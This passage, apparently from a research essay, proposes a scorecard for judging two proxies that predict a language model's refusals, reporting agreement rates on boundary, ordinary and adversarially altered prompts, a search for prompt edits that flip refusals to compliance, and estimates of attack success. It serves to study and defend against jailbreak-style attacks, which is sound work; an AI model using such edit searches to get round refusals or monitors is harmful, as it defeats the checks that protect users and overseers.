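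On the altered prompts, A agrees with the model no more often than a proxy that always outputs "refuse". On ordinary prompts, B agrees with the model only as often as the best constant answer when the prompts are harmless, and less often when they are openly harmful. However, its kappas there show that it identifies some of the model's unusual decisions.

B's lead of 18 percentage points on boundary prompts is probably real. Because both proxies answered the same prompts, the researcher can compare them prompt by prompt, as Miller recommends. Suppose A alone was right on 30 of the 300 prompts and B alone was right on 84. The 95% interval for B's lead is then 11 to 25 points if the prompts are independent. In the worst case, where the three wordings of a request always behave alike, the interval widens to 6 to 30 points.

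The researcher also tests the other direction by searching for prompt edits that change each proxy's output from "refuse" to "comply", then running 100 of the edited prompts per proxy on the model. The model complies with 8 of the prompts found using A, 45 of those found using B, and 5 of 100 prompts with random edits of the same size.

If a company wants to send a human agent the requests its main model would refuse, without running the model first, and its customers mostly send harmless requests, A is the better choice. On the 2,000 harmless prompts, A flags 40, 30 of them correctly, while B flags 44, 22 of them correctly. A's poor results on altered prompts matter little as long as customers have no reason to attack the system.

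B is the better choice for a safety team that wants to estimate how often attacks on the model succeed. The model complied with 20% of the altered prompts. A predicts 6%, less than a third of the actual rate, so it would make the model look more robust than it is. B predicts 26%, which is too high but much closer. B also identifies 48 of the 60 successful attacks, compared with 9 for A. The 95% intervals for these shares are about 68% to 88% for B and 8% to 26% for A, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

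This scorecard gives no reason to use either proxy to locate a mechanism, because it doesn't include a causal test.

### Objections

The single number for A and B mostly reflects how many ordinary prompts the researcher happened to include. Single numbers also often fail to give a reliable ranking. Klein and colleagues re-examined a benchmark that ranks vision models partly by their error consistency with people. Apart from one clear leader, the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models could have been second. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) splits the reliability of judges into four parts instead of giving one score. Still, a single number is easier to compare, and few readers will study two tables for every proxy. A reasonable compromise is to choose one headline number for the intended use before testing, such as the share of successful attacks that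 the proxy recognises, and publish the full tables with it.

Another objection is that any pass mark would be arbitrary. The proposal doesn't set one because what counts as good enough depends on the task, a point Chehbouni and colleagues make about judges. Comparing how bad the two kinds of error are is often enough to choose between proxies. On the altered prompts, B has 39 fewer missed compliances than A and 21 more missed refusals. B is therefore better if a missed compliance is more than about half as bad as a missed refusal, which is true of almost any safety use. On openly harmful prompts without alterations, A has fewer errors of both kinds, so it is the better choice however the errors are weighted. These comparisons don't settle whether either proxy is good enough to use at all, and people who weight the errors differently will disagree about that.

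A search for errors is never complete, and a failed search is weak evidence unless readers know how hard someone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point about drug trials that report no side effects, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The equivalent for a proxy is to report the search methods, the number of attempts, the computing time and whether the searcher had access to the proxy's weights. The number of disagreements found is then a minimum, and two proxies are comparable if they went through the same search. A real weakness of item 6 is that researchers can get a better score by searching less hard. Having someone other than the proxy's developer do the search would help.

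The strongest practical objection is the amount of computing and labor required. Running the model and checking the labels take more time and effort than the statistics, since resampling is quick and the software library *evalci* (2026) handles clustered and paired comparisons. Running every prompt in the scorecard ten times would take 46,000 runs. Chehbouni and colleagues suggest concentrating the most intensive tests on a small, targeted sample. Running the boundary prompts, the altered prompts and 200 of the ordinary prompts ten times each, and the rest once, would reduce the total to 11,800. The ceiling for ordinary prompts would be less precise, but the model's decisions vary least on those prompts.

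Outside researchers cannot run causal tests if a company keeps its model's activations private. Under item 7, they can still publish a complete scorecard as long as they claim only that the proxy matches the model's decisions.

If a model changes every few weeks, repeating every test after each update could take too many resources. It then makes sense to rerun the boundary and altered prompts first, because a quick check on ordinary prompts alone could miss the change.
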